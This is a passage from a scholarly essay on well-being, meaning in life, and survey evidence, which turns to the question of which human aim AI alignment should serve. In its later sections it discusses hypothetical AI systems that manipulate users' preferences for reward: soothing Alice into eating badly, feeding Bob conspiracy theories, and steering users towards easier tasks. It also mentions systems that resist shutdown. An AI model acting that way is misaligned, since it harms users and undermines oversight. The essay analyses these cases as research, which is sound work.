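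|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | 10 | 25 | 15 | −5 |
| Twegan | 10 | 12 | 2 | 8 |
| Fregan | 12 | 20 | 8 | 4 |

On Masny's theory, Twegan had the best life and Megan the worst. Fletcher thinks it more reasonable to rank Fregan first and to be indifferent between the twins. For readers who dislike a pleasant life scoring below zero, Masny offers a milder formula, well-being squared divided by potential. Megan would then score 4, Twegan about 8.3 and Fregan 7.2, so the order would stay the same.

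Masny accepts that, all else being equal, it is better never to have had a talent than to have it and not use it. He points to the basketball player Michael Jordan, who found it maddening that his team could have won a seventh title. Masny expects that Jordan would be glad to learn that he could not have won it. Perhaps he would, but Jordan has spent years thinking about that title, while Megan never gave soccer a thought. Her case involves wasted potential without the frustration that usually comes with it, and without that frustration the waste does not seem to make her life worse. Fletcher also objects that, on Masny's theory, we would need to know how well a life could have gone to know whether it went well, and we almost never know that. Masny replies that his theory is meant to explain what makes a life good, and that no theory of well-being offers more than rough guidance in practice.

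Zhou (2024), in *Well-being, Meaning, and Wasted Potential*, argues that what Masny calls wasted potential is really a loss of meaning. The grass counter seems to be a counterexample. Masny measures potential in units of well-being. If well-being consists in satisfying informed preferences, a man who wants above all to count grass, and whom nobody can feasibly change, has realised nearly all of his potential, even though he could make a living from mathematics. A preference theorist could therefore accept the Dual Theory and still find nothing wrong with his life. To say that he wasted his talent, she would have to hold that mathematics could have been better for him than the counting he preferred.

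## What surveys and experiments show about meaning, happiness and choice

Philosophers on every side of this dispute rely on their reactions to imaginary lives. Fletcher expects readers to think that Fregan's life went better than Twegan's, and Wolf expects them to find something missing in the life of the man who copies out *War and Peace*. Experimenters can check these expectations by describing lives to many people and asking for ratings. If most people share a reaction, anyone defending a theory that rejects it has to explain why people react that way. A reaction is weaker evidence if it depends on the wording or if few people outside philosophy have it.

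### What people count as a meaningful life

*The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life* (Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson, 2020) reports six experiments with 2,539 people. Participants rated how meaningful characters' lives were. The characters differed in how fulfilled they felt and how worthwhile their activities were. If participants were subjectivists about meaning, only fulfilment would affect their ratings. If they agreed with Stevenson, only the effects on others would matter. If they agreed with Wolf, who requires both fulfilment and worthwhile activity, fulfilment would add no meaning to a worthless activity.

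The ratings fitted none of these theories. Participants rated a life as more meaningful when the person felt fulfilled and when the person benefited others, and each factor raised the ratings even without the other. Fulfilment did so even when it came from copying out a dictionary by hand, which is very close to Wolf's own example. Prinzing and colleagues call this the independent-additive theory.

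The evidence on pointless activities is less consistent. In one experiment, participants thought a life of collecting rubber bands was no less meaningful than a life of tasting fine wine. In a larger experiment with a wider range of activities, participants rated sensible lives as more meaningful than pointless ones, but fulfilment made a bigger difference. Morality mattered more than either fulfilment or the type of activity. Participants denied that people who did morally bad things had meaningful lives, however fulfilled they felt, though they still rated a fulfilled wrongdoer above an unfulfilled one. They thought morally good people had meaningful lives even without fulfilment, which supports Metz's view of the bored Mother Teresa over Wolf's.

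Most participants would therefore probably say that the grass counter's life has some meaning, but less than an equally contented life spent on something sensible. This gives subjectivism about meaning some support, since the grass counter's life has no meaning on Wolf's theory. But participants' judgments about wrongdoers count against subjectivism, because a fulfilled wrongdoer could have a meaningful life on Frankfurt's theory.

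The averages may also hide a disagreement between participants. Suppose half of them gave a life 5 points if the person was fulfilled and 1 if not, while the other half gave it 5 if the activity was worthwhile and 1 if not. The average would be 1 for a life with neither feature, 3 for a life with one and 5 for a life with both. This pattern is perfectly additive, even though no participant holds an additive theory. Something like this could easily happen if, as Wolf suggests, people sometimes use "meaningful" for how a life feels and sometimes for what the person has done.

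Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, tested hypotheses drawn from Wolf and Kauppinen. In their first study, participants rated lives as more meaningful when the people living them were successful, competent and engaged in valuable goals. In the second, the order of events in a life and the way they formed a whole also affected the ratings, as Kauppinen would predict. Kauppinen's own comparison of Maria, Joan, James and Harry left it unclear whether the shape of their lives mattered or only the good they did. The second study is better evidence that other people care about shape, although participants might have been responding to a good story, as Strawson could point out.

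### What people count as a life that goes well

Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, put a similar question about well-being. They recruited 1,253 people online and gave each of them one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The stories varied how happy he was, how much he achieved or whether he had wanted that career, and held the other two factors fixed. Participants then rated how well his life went for him from 1 to 7. The averages were as follows:

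| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Preference satisfaction | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three factors affected the ratings, but unhappiness lowered them far more than failure or an unwanted career did. Participants judged Richard no worse off when he had wanted a different career than when he had no particular career in mind.

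A second experiment, with 1,128 people, included stories in which a character had either happiness or the life they wanted, but not both. In one, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and is happy, but she has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris and would still choose that life if she could. In another, she is the famous ballerina and would choose the same life again, but she feels bad from morning to night. Across these stories and similar ones about a doctor and a business owner, the happy characters who lacked what they wanted scored 5.57 on average, while the unhappy characters who had what they wanted scored 3.71, below the midpoint of the scale.

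This is a difficulty for the view that satisfying informed preferences is enough. Bronsteen and colleagues did not state that Jenny's preference was informed, but the unhappy ballerina knows from experience what her life is like. A preference theorist could say that participants did not believe she wanted it, since most people want not to be miserable. The stories may also have been uneven, with Jenny's unhappiness more extreme than her satisfaction. To address this, the researchers asked participants how happy, satisfied and successful each character was, and used the answers to predict the well-being ratings. In the comparison between happiness and preferences, perceived happiness had a weight of 0.66 and perceived satisfaction 0.09.

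Philosophers tend to hold different views from other people. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, 53% of philosophers accepted an objective list theory, 19% a desire theory and 13% hedonism. Philosophers may have the same first reactions as everyone else but revise them after studying the theories. Or they may react differently from the start, because of their training or the sort of person who takes up philosophy. If so, their agreement about an example such as the grass counter would be weaker evidence than it looks.

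### Whether happiness and a sense of meaning come apart

Psychologists more often ask people about their own lives. In *Some key differences between a happy life and a meaningful life*, Baumeister, Vohs and colleagues (2013) surveyed 397 American adults three times over a month and let them decide what "happy" and "meaningful" meant. People who rated themselves happier also tended to rate their lives as more meaningful. The two ratings correlated at 0.63 in one survey and 0.70 in another, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

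The researchers calculated how each of many other answers was related to happiness after adjusting for meaning, and to meaning after adjusting for happiness. Being able to buy what one wants was associated with more happiness (0.38), but its association with meaning (−0.11) was too small to distinguish from chance. Good health was also associated with happiness but not with meaning. Stress was associated with less happiness (−0.47) but more meaning (0.18), and parents who spent more time looking after children reported more meaning but no more happiness.

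Before any adjustment, people who tried to help others in need were slightly happier than average (0.11) and reported more meaning (0.24). The link with happiness disappeared only when the researchers compared people who found their lives equally meaningful, so the adjusted figures don't show that meaningful activities make people unhappy. One explanation is that helping makes life more meaningful, which in turn makes people happier, but a survey like this cannot show what causes what.

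Baumeister and colleagues call their results tentative because, with so many correlations, some will arise by chance. They also left out a few correlations that made little sense to them, which may have removed some flukes but also made the remaining pattern look tidier than the data were. The Psychologist, a British magazine, added that the findings are specific to North America and depend on how participants understood the words.

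A much larger Dutch survey supports part of the pattern. In *What Makes Life Meaningful?*, Berendsen, Dur and Kesternich (2026) surveyed 2,608 working-age adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. When asked to describe in their own words what matters for a meaningful life, 53% mentioned helping others and 43% mentioned contributing to society. For a happy life, the most common answers were close relationships (55%) and health (41%). People mentioned relationships in response to both questions, but they wrote more about supporting others when asked about meaning and more about feeling loved when asked about happiness.

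Each respondent also rated three fictional 40-year-olds whose family, job, income and dedication to work varied at random, so the researchers could tell how much each feature affected the ratings. Having children raised only the meaning ratings, a high income raised only the happiness ratings, and dedication to work raised both equally. The results were similar but weaker when respondents rated their own lives. Parents reported much more meaning and slightly more happiness than people without children, and the correlation between meaning and happiness was 0.64, almost exactly what the American researchers had found.

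Comparisons between countries give similar results. Using Gallup polls from 132 nations, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found in 2014 that people in rich nations were more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor nations were more likely to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Religion explained part of the difference. The first results of the Global Flourishing Study, which covers more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, showed a broadly similar pattern in 2025. Within the Netherlands, religious respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to consider meaning at least as important as happiness.

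The surveys separate meaning from comfort much better than they separate it from preference satisfaction. Baumeister and colleagues interpret theirs as showing that getting what one wants has little to do with meaning, but they asked mainly about money, health and ease. A father who wants above all to bring up his children well satisfies a strong preference by doing so, even if he is tired and short of money.

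Surveys also show that most people want meaning. Dutch respondents rated the importance of a meaningful life at 7.4 out of 10 on average, and the importance of a happy life at 8.4. Of these respondents, 53% rated happiness higher, 38% rated the two equally, and 9% rated meaning higher. So a preference theorist can agree that a meaningless life would be bad for most people, because it would deprive them of something they want. She can't say this about the grass counter, who wants only to count blades of grass.

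### Whether people choose what they think is best for them

Ratings of how important something is do not show what people would give up for it. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked people to choose between imaginary options and to predict which would make them happier or more satisfied. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and leaves less time for sleep.

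People usually chose the option they thought would make them happier, with some systematic exceptions. Among people who expected the same happiness from an option, those who expected it to bring a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status were more likely to choose it. If these exceptions are mistakes, a behavioural economist might want to correct for them when inferring what people prefer. But Benjamin and his colleagues took seriously the possibility that people knowingly want things besides happiness, as UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* describes.

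That alternative is plausible, and it counts against using happiness alone to measure how well people satisfy their preferences. It does not show whether a sense of purpose is part of a person's well-being, because someone could choose the job with more purpose either because she thinks it is better for her or because she accepts a worse life for the sake of something she cares about, as Metz's patriot does. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may find it easier to give up $60,000 a year in a questionnaire than in real life.

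Other surveys have tried to estimate how much people value different aspects of life. In 2014 Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between bundles of these aspects, and estimated high values for family, health, security, freedom and happiness, among others. According to Berendsen and colleagues' summary of *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), almost 900 people made a series of choices between aspects of well-being, including several measures of meaning, and valued family, money and health most.

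Meaning may therefore rank lower when people have to trade it against something else than when they rate it alone. But the categories overlap, since Dutch respondents often named family when they explained what made life meaningful. Someone who puts family first in a survey may be choosing one of her main sources of meaning, so the value she places on "meaning" may understate how much she values a meaningful life.

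### Reactions to the experience machine

Philosophers have used people's reluctance to enter Nozick's experience machine as evidence that well-being involves more than experience. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 77% said they would not enter.

Felipe De Brigard suspected that people's answers partly reflected a reluctance to leave the life they knew, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could either stay or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed, compared with 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

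If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, most of them would have left in every version. De Brigard's results weaken Nozick's argument because they suggest that attachment to a familiar life explains some of the refusals. But they do not defeat his objection to hedonism, because just over half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives were willing to give up a familiar life for an unknown one. Status quo bias should have made them want to stay. The most natural explanation is that many people care to some degree about contact with reality, though some of the students may simply have been curious.

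In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to connect themselves to a machine. Part of the aversion to the machine may be to tanks and electrodes, or to leaving one's family behind. But a person who takes a pill can still go home to her family, so she also gives up less contact with reality. Her preference for the pill therefore does not show that reality is unimportant to her.

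Asking about somebody else's life avoids status quo bias. Bronsteen and colleagues describe a study in which Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron told participants about a man who is cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after learning about the deception. His cheerfulness influenced the ratings most, whatever term the question used. But the deception made more difference when participants were asked whether he had a good or enviable life than when they were asked whether he was happy.

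This is better evidence about well-being than a choice to enter or leave a machine, because a person can refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to her own good. It suggests that people think deception makes a life somewhat worse but that feeling good matters more. This view doesn't fit well with either hedonism or Nozick's position.

### A sense of meaning and a meaningful life

Surveys measure people's sense of meaning in their own lives. *Meaning in Life Research* reports that recent work divides it into three parts: the feeling that life is worth living, the belief that it has aims, and the perception that it makes sense. Psychologists call the third part coherence, but a person could feel that her life makes sense without having consistent preferences, or the reverse.

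This sense of meaning can also be mistaken, if objectivists or hybrid theorists about meaning are right. *Can there be overly meaningful lives?* uses the example of a depressed Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who showed that handwashing could prevent deaths on maternity wards. His work saved lives, so his life could be highly meaningful even if it felt meaningless to him. Conversely, Fuhrer (2024) argues in *A Quest for a Meaningful Life* that the pursuit of meaning can lead people to endorse conspiracy theories or extremist ideologies. A convert to such an ideology might rate her life 10 out of 10 for meaning. On Frankfurt's theory she could be right, but on Wolf's she would be right only if the cause deserved her devotion.

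*Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a 2023 review of survey findings, covers only people's own appraisals of their lives because nobody can measure how much good a life really contributes. A subjectivist about meaning may think that the surveys come close to measuring actual meaning, but she still has to check that they ask about the right attitude. On Svensson's theory, for example, a woman who wrongly believes that she has finished a great novel may feel that her life is meaningful even though the desire that matters most to her is unfulfilled.

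Judgements about other people's lives can be wrong as well. In the Dutch survey, women thought that having children made men slightly less happy (by 0.11 points), while men thought it made men happier (by 0.27), so at least one group must be wrong about men. Baumeister and colleagues also asked 124 students how lasting happiness and meaning are. They rated meaning as far more lasting, at 5.26 out of 7 against 3.81 for happiness. Yet in the main survey, people's reports of happiness were at least as stable over the month as their reports of meaning.

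In that case the researchers could compare a common belief with measurements of the thing it was about. There is no such measurement of whether the grass counter's life is meaningless, or whether it goes well for him. If nine people in ten agreed about him, a theorist who disagreed would need to explain why so many were wrong. She might say that they were imagining his life as their own, or had not really accepted that he knew the alternatives and still preferred to count. Experimenters could test both explanations by changing how they describe him, but they would still need an argument to show which description leads people to judge his life more accurately.

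## Coherent preferences as the aim of AI alignment

People who build AI systems can't wait for philosophers to agree about the grass counter. An assistant that helps a woman plan her career has to serve something, whether that is what she asks for, what she wants or what is good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that a system could be aligned with:

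- Instructions: it does what the person tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what she means by her instructions.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows that she prefers.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want it to do if she were rational and informed.
- Interests or well-being: it does what is objectively best for her.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this.

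Gabriel works down the list because he finds problems with each earlier target. A system that follows instructions literally could repeat the mistake of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. A system that follows intentions would avoid this, but a person can intend something foolish or cruel, and a fast system may have to act before she has formed any intention. Her behaviour shows only how she chooses in situations she has faced, which may not include emergencies. People also choose things that harm them, and some want to hurt others. Informed preferences would correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but as Hume argued, someone can be fully informed and reason well in pursuit of almost any aim.

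Some philosophers, including Kant and Parfit, hold that rationality also requires people to choose aims worth having. Gabriel gives the example of a man who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of his relationships and health. On this view, the man is irrational because his goal is worthless, and a system that served only rational preferences in this sense would not help him count. Gabriel does not adopt this solution, because philosophers disagree about whether rationality applies to aims at all, and those who think it does disagree about which aims it requires. He looks for a less contested target instead. Gabriel's example is easier to judge than Rawls's, because a man who ruins his health may be badly off even if counting is worthwhile.

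### Preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a set of four theses preferentism, and they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The third is that a system aligned with one person acts to satisfy her preferences as far as possible. The fourth is that a system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

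Someone can hold that an AI serving one person should aim to satisfy that person's coherent preferences without holding that well-being consists in satisfying them. She may regard preferences as the best available evidence of what is good for people, as Hausman does, or think that a company shouldn't overrule its customers. So satisfying preferences might still be the right aim for AI systems even if it isn't enough for a good life, but a system could then do its job perfectly and leave its user with a bad life.

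Support for combining preferences comes partly from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that the system's do too, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem places no more limits on what people prefer than the axioms do. If the coherent Caligula's utility function has a positive weight, his enjoyment of torture counts in favour of torture.

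Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to find out what alignment researchers mean by human values. They started from four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and selected 94 to read closely. Of these, 79% neither define nor describe values. Preferences are used as a proxy for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% base values on principles instead. Utility maximisation is used in 87%.

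These figures may overstate how far the whole field relies on preferences. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and researchers who cite them are likely to use similar methods. The readers agreed about 86% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined values, and chance could explain much of that agreement. Still, the finding about preferences is so lopsided that moderate error would not reverse it.

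### Learning preferences from choices

Preferences appeal to engineers partly because a system can estimate them from what people choose. People don't always choose what they prefer, so the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more likely but not certain. The probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

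The number β (beta) represents how reliably the person chooses the better option. If β is 0, he chooses at random. As β grows, he comes closer to choosing the best option every time.

Suppose the grass counter gets a utility of 1 from counting grass and 0 from seeing his friend, and β is 2. The exponentials are then about 7.39 for counting and 1 for seeing his friend, so he chooses counting with a probability of 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 88%. A system that observes him works backwards from his choices. If he counts grass on 88 afternoons out of 100 and sees his friend on the other 12, the natural logarithm of 88 ÷ 12 is about 2, so the system infers that β times the gap in utility is about 2.

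The system can infer only this product from his choices. The gap might be 1 and β 2, or he might have a stronger preference (a gap of 2) and act on it less reliably (a β of 1). The gap might even be −1 and β −2, in which case he prefers his friend but tends to choose what he likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out perverse explanations like this one. The system therefore has to start with assumptions about how people make mistakes.

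With the right assumptions, the system can infer that the man prefers counting to being with his friend, but not whether counting is worth doing. It would calculate the same gap in utility for a man who chose mathematics over television just as often. It also can't distinguish Ruth, who loves cataloguing letters, from Joan, who only dreads being idle, because adding a constant to every utility leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

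Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend richer models, in which people sensibly use their limited time and attention. Such a model would give more weight to a choice made after long thought than to a slice of cake grabbed from the front of a cafeteria display. That should help with mistaken choices, but not with the grass counter, who isn't making a mistake.

They also object that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose a girl practises the cello instead of watching television. She may love the music, or she may want to please her teacher. Both explanations fit everything she has done so far, but they support different advice about whether she should keep playing if the teacher moves away.

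A reward function can also fail to account for the order of events in a life. It scores each moment and adds up the scores, so if each score depends only on what is happening at that moment, the order does not affect the total. Kauppinen's Maria, who works her way up to become a leading scientist, would get the same total if she lived the same moments in reverse. Engineers can avoid this by including enough of her past in the description of each moment, but they have to know which parts of her past matter.

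The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. These judgments are usually much narrower than preferences about how to live. For example, people may judge which answer better follows the user's instructions. If a user asked for an efficient route around every lawn in the city, a chatbot could score well by planning one.

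### Filling in missing comparisons

A utility function assigns every option a number, so it ranks every pair of options, including pairs the person has never managed to rank. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern as accepting the picture of a person with complete preferences only "for the moment". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Savage among several theorists who went further and argued that rationality does not require completeness. Someone who tosses a coin between two careers chooses one without ranking it above the other, so the fact that people do choose in the end, which defenders of completeness often cite, does not show that their preferences are complete.

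Demanding coherence can still help. An assistant that detects a circle in someone's preferences, like the one among ice cream, pie and cake, can point it out so that they can reconsider. But Completeness is different, because meeting it means adding preferences as well as correcting them.

Suppose an assistant must score the two futures of the woman who cannot decide whether to have a child, and it gives parenthood 5.1 and remaining childless 5. The assistant would then favour parenthood in everything it arranged or recommended, even though she has never judged it to be better. Equal scores would also misrepresent her, because she is torn, not indifferent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that push people towards particular careers or forms of society in this way.

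One argument for filling in the gaps is that other people could exploit anyone who has them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends Completeness with a money pump. Imagine a student who cannot rank medical school against music school. She has a place at medical school with a $1,000 grant. Since she doesn't prefer this to music school, she may exchange it for a place at music school. Since she doesn't prefer music school to medical school without the grant, she may exchange again. She is back at medical school but has lost the $1,000 grant.

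Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, points out that she can protect herself by never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up medical school with the grant, she will refuse medical school without it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formalises this defence and proves theorems about when agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. The paper was a reply to John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that such agents follow plans that are certain to turn out worse than some alternative.

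The rule makes the student's choice depend on her past. Another student with the same tastes who had never been offered a grant could move from music school to medical school without breaking the rule. Gustafsson thinks a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead, but it doesn't seem irrational to consider what you gave up. One comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the proposal still fills in the missing preferences, just at the first step. But even if the student acted from then on as though she had ranked the schools, that would not show she had ranked them before she chose.

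Thornley is mainly interested in the preferences of AI systems. A system with no preference between being shut down and staying on might not resist shutdown. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply the same idea to assistants that perform many tasks. An assistant that prefers succeeding at easy tasks to succeeding at hard ones can do better by persuading its users to ask for easier things. It would gain nothing by this if it had preferences only within each task, but nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.

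The argument also matters for human preferences. If the student can avoid exploitation without ranking the schools, an assistant does not need to rank them on her behalf to protect her from it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. "Coherent" is used differently here, to mean that people's extrapolated wishes agree with one another. The system would act where these wishes converged and hold back where they conflicted.

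The proposal idealises everyone at once, so it raises the same questions as idealising one person. More knowledge would not change the grass counter's mind. Growing up further together with other people might, because he could have learned to love their company. But this idealised version of him would have had a different past, and the actual grass counter might find that version's wishes alien.

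In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) place the proposal among those that judge everything by one privileged set of preferences. They see nothing wrong with this if the designers choose a set that leads to good results. But choosing that set requires a value judgement that the designers cannot derive from the mathematics.

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always a single set of idealised values to find. A person might reflect alone or with friends, for a year or a thousand years, and meet the arguments in any order. The resulting versions of her might disagree, and she would have to rely on her present values to judge which way of reflecting is best. Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point decide what to value, and cannot leave this entirely to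 an imagined version of themselves.

Savage had a small version of this problem when he revised his choices between gambles, but he at least made the revision himself. If an AI system extrapolates people's wishes, its engineers may make Carlsmith's decision for everyone else.

### Whether serving wants would serve meaning

A defender of preferences can accept many of these criticisms and still deny that AI systems need meaning as a separate aim. Most people want meaningful lives, as the Dutch survey found. If a woman would hate a future in which machines did everything worthwhile, a system that served her wants would leave her some real work to do. If she would object to a drug that made idleness feel meaningful, the system wouldn't give it to her. If she wants her values to keep developing, it would let them. For any other ingredient of a good life that critics name, the defender will answer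 that people who want it will get it and that nobody should force it on the rest.

This is the best defence of preferences, and it may be good enough for many people, but it depends on whether the system can find out what they want. A woman who wants to write a novel may spend most evenings watching videos, and a system that learned from her evenings would infer that she prefers the videos. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Her viewing history mostly records her immediate wants, so the system could miss her wish to write, which probably belongs to a deeper layer.

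It is also unclear what the system should provide for someone who wants a meaningful life. Suppose a man joins an extremist movement because he wants his life to mean something. If the system relies on his idea of meaning, it will help the movement. If it instead aims for what would really make his life meaningful, it needs a theory of meaning. The defender hoped to leave such questions to each person's preferences, but a preference for a meaningful life raises them again.

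Some people don't want meaning at all. An AI that served the grass counter's preferences would find him more lawns. Many people would think this was the right way to treat him, even if they considered his life meaningless, because constantly urging him to take up mathematics would annoy him and probably fail. That is a good reason to leave him alone, but it doesn't show that he lacks nothing.

People who have learned to want too little pose a more serious problem, because there are many of them. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may become reconciled to deprivation. A woman who grew up where no girls went to university might never have wanted to go. A defender of coherent preferences can often say that her preferences are uninformed. But if she learned what university was like and still had no interest, because she had long ago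 settled into another life, a system that served her informed preferences would have nothing to improve.

### Systems that change what people want

The defence also takes people's wants as given, although an AI system can change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

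In a simpler example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step a system can show him some or do nothing. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing at 100. After three showings, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this aim.

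Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result about systems that can permanently change how someone evaluates things. If her average rating after the change would be higher than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

This makes the grass counter relevant to AI, even though Arpaly could reasonably doubt that such a man exists. A system rewarded for satisfying preferences would get more reward by producing people rather like him, with simple wants that are easy to meet. Forrester's desire machine would be the extreme case.

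Designers could avoid Bob's case by using a different self to judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a problem with each:

| What the system maximises | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Her ratings at the time | It can gain by making her easier to please |
| Her final self's ratings | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her initial self's ratings | It can lock in views she would have outgrown |
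| The ratings of the selves she would have had without the system | It cannot help her improve on those selves |
| Her ratings at the time, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do very little |
| Her ratings one step ahead | It can still gain from clickbait |
| One privileged self's ratings | Someone has to choose that self |
| Only what every possible self finds at least as good as inaction | Often nothing but inaction qualifies |

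A system that relies on a person's initial self gains nothing merely by making her easier to please, but it can still lead her into a life she dislikes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. A system that served this ambition would encourage him to write. Once he was a poet, he would come to dislike the life, rating each step at −10, and the system would keep him at it to serve a wish he no longer had.

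The defender can point out that most people already object to manipulation, so a system that respected their present wants would not manipulate them. This is the right answer about Alice, but people also want teachers and therapists to influence them, and they cannot always tell in advance which changes they will be glad of. Suppose Bob is a child, and the system gives him piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He rates the first lesson at −100 and every later one at 100. The mathematics is unchanged, but many people would now want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story can make the influence on Bob seem desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which of his ratings to trust.

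A subjectivist about well-being can explain part of the difference. Conspiracy theories are usually false, so Bob's new preferences rest on mistakes, while a love of the piano does not. But suppose Bob took lessons in counting grass instead, and came to love it without any false beliefs. If the piano lessons still seem better for him, something other than false beliefs must explain why, perhaps what the piano offers him or how much of the rest of his life counting grass displaces.

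These cases are all invented, so they show that each aim can go wrong, but not how often it would. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that existing platforms affect people. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither result shows that a platform has changed what people want from life, which would be much harder to measure.

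Kanwal and Tran think some influence is unavoidable and try to limit it. They propose that a system promote a person's well-being under five constraints. Her layers of preference should not conflict too much, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. The system should not change her preferences too far or too fast relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened without it. It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

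These constraints would rule out what happened to Bob, at least if the conspiracy theories were false. But a system could still turn someone into a grass counter if it did so slowly and the total change stayed within the limit. His preferences would be coherent, he would endorse the result, and he would have no false beliefs about grass. Tightening the limit would prevent this, but also an equally large change towards music. Kanwal and Tran accept that designers need further judgements about which changes are improvements. Their definition of well-being includes satisfied preferences and unspecified objective dimensions of human flourishing. If worthwhile activity is one of those dimensions, the system could count the loss of his other interests against the change, but it would then be aiming at more than his preferences.

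## Aiming AI at a person's good, including meaning

If an AI system is to treat a man's lost interests as a reason against a change in his preferences, its designers need some idea of what made those interests worth keeping. Several recent proposals give AI systems an aim other than satisfying preferences. They differ in how much they assume about what makes a life good, and those that assume the least offer the least guidance about the grass counter.

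### Four alternatives to preferences

The most ambitious target is human flourishing. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm. It compares alignment research, most of which tries to prevent harm, with twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on mental illness until some psychologists began to study well-being too. A chatbot could pass every safety test and still flatter its users, or keep them talking when they would gain more from doing something else. Some of the paper's writers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they write in their own names.

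Laukkonen and colleagues count health, satisfaction with life, meaning, character and close relationships as parts of flourishing, and they decline to choose between theories of well-being. They suggest training systems on long-term interactions, so that a system learns to resist a user's passing wish when it conflicts with a goal the user has stated. If a woman has said that she wants to write a novel, a system that remembers this could give her novel more weight than her request for another video. They compare such a system to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. They would also let people choose a system that simply follows instructions.

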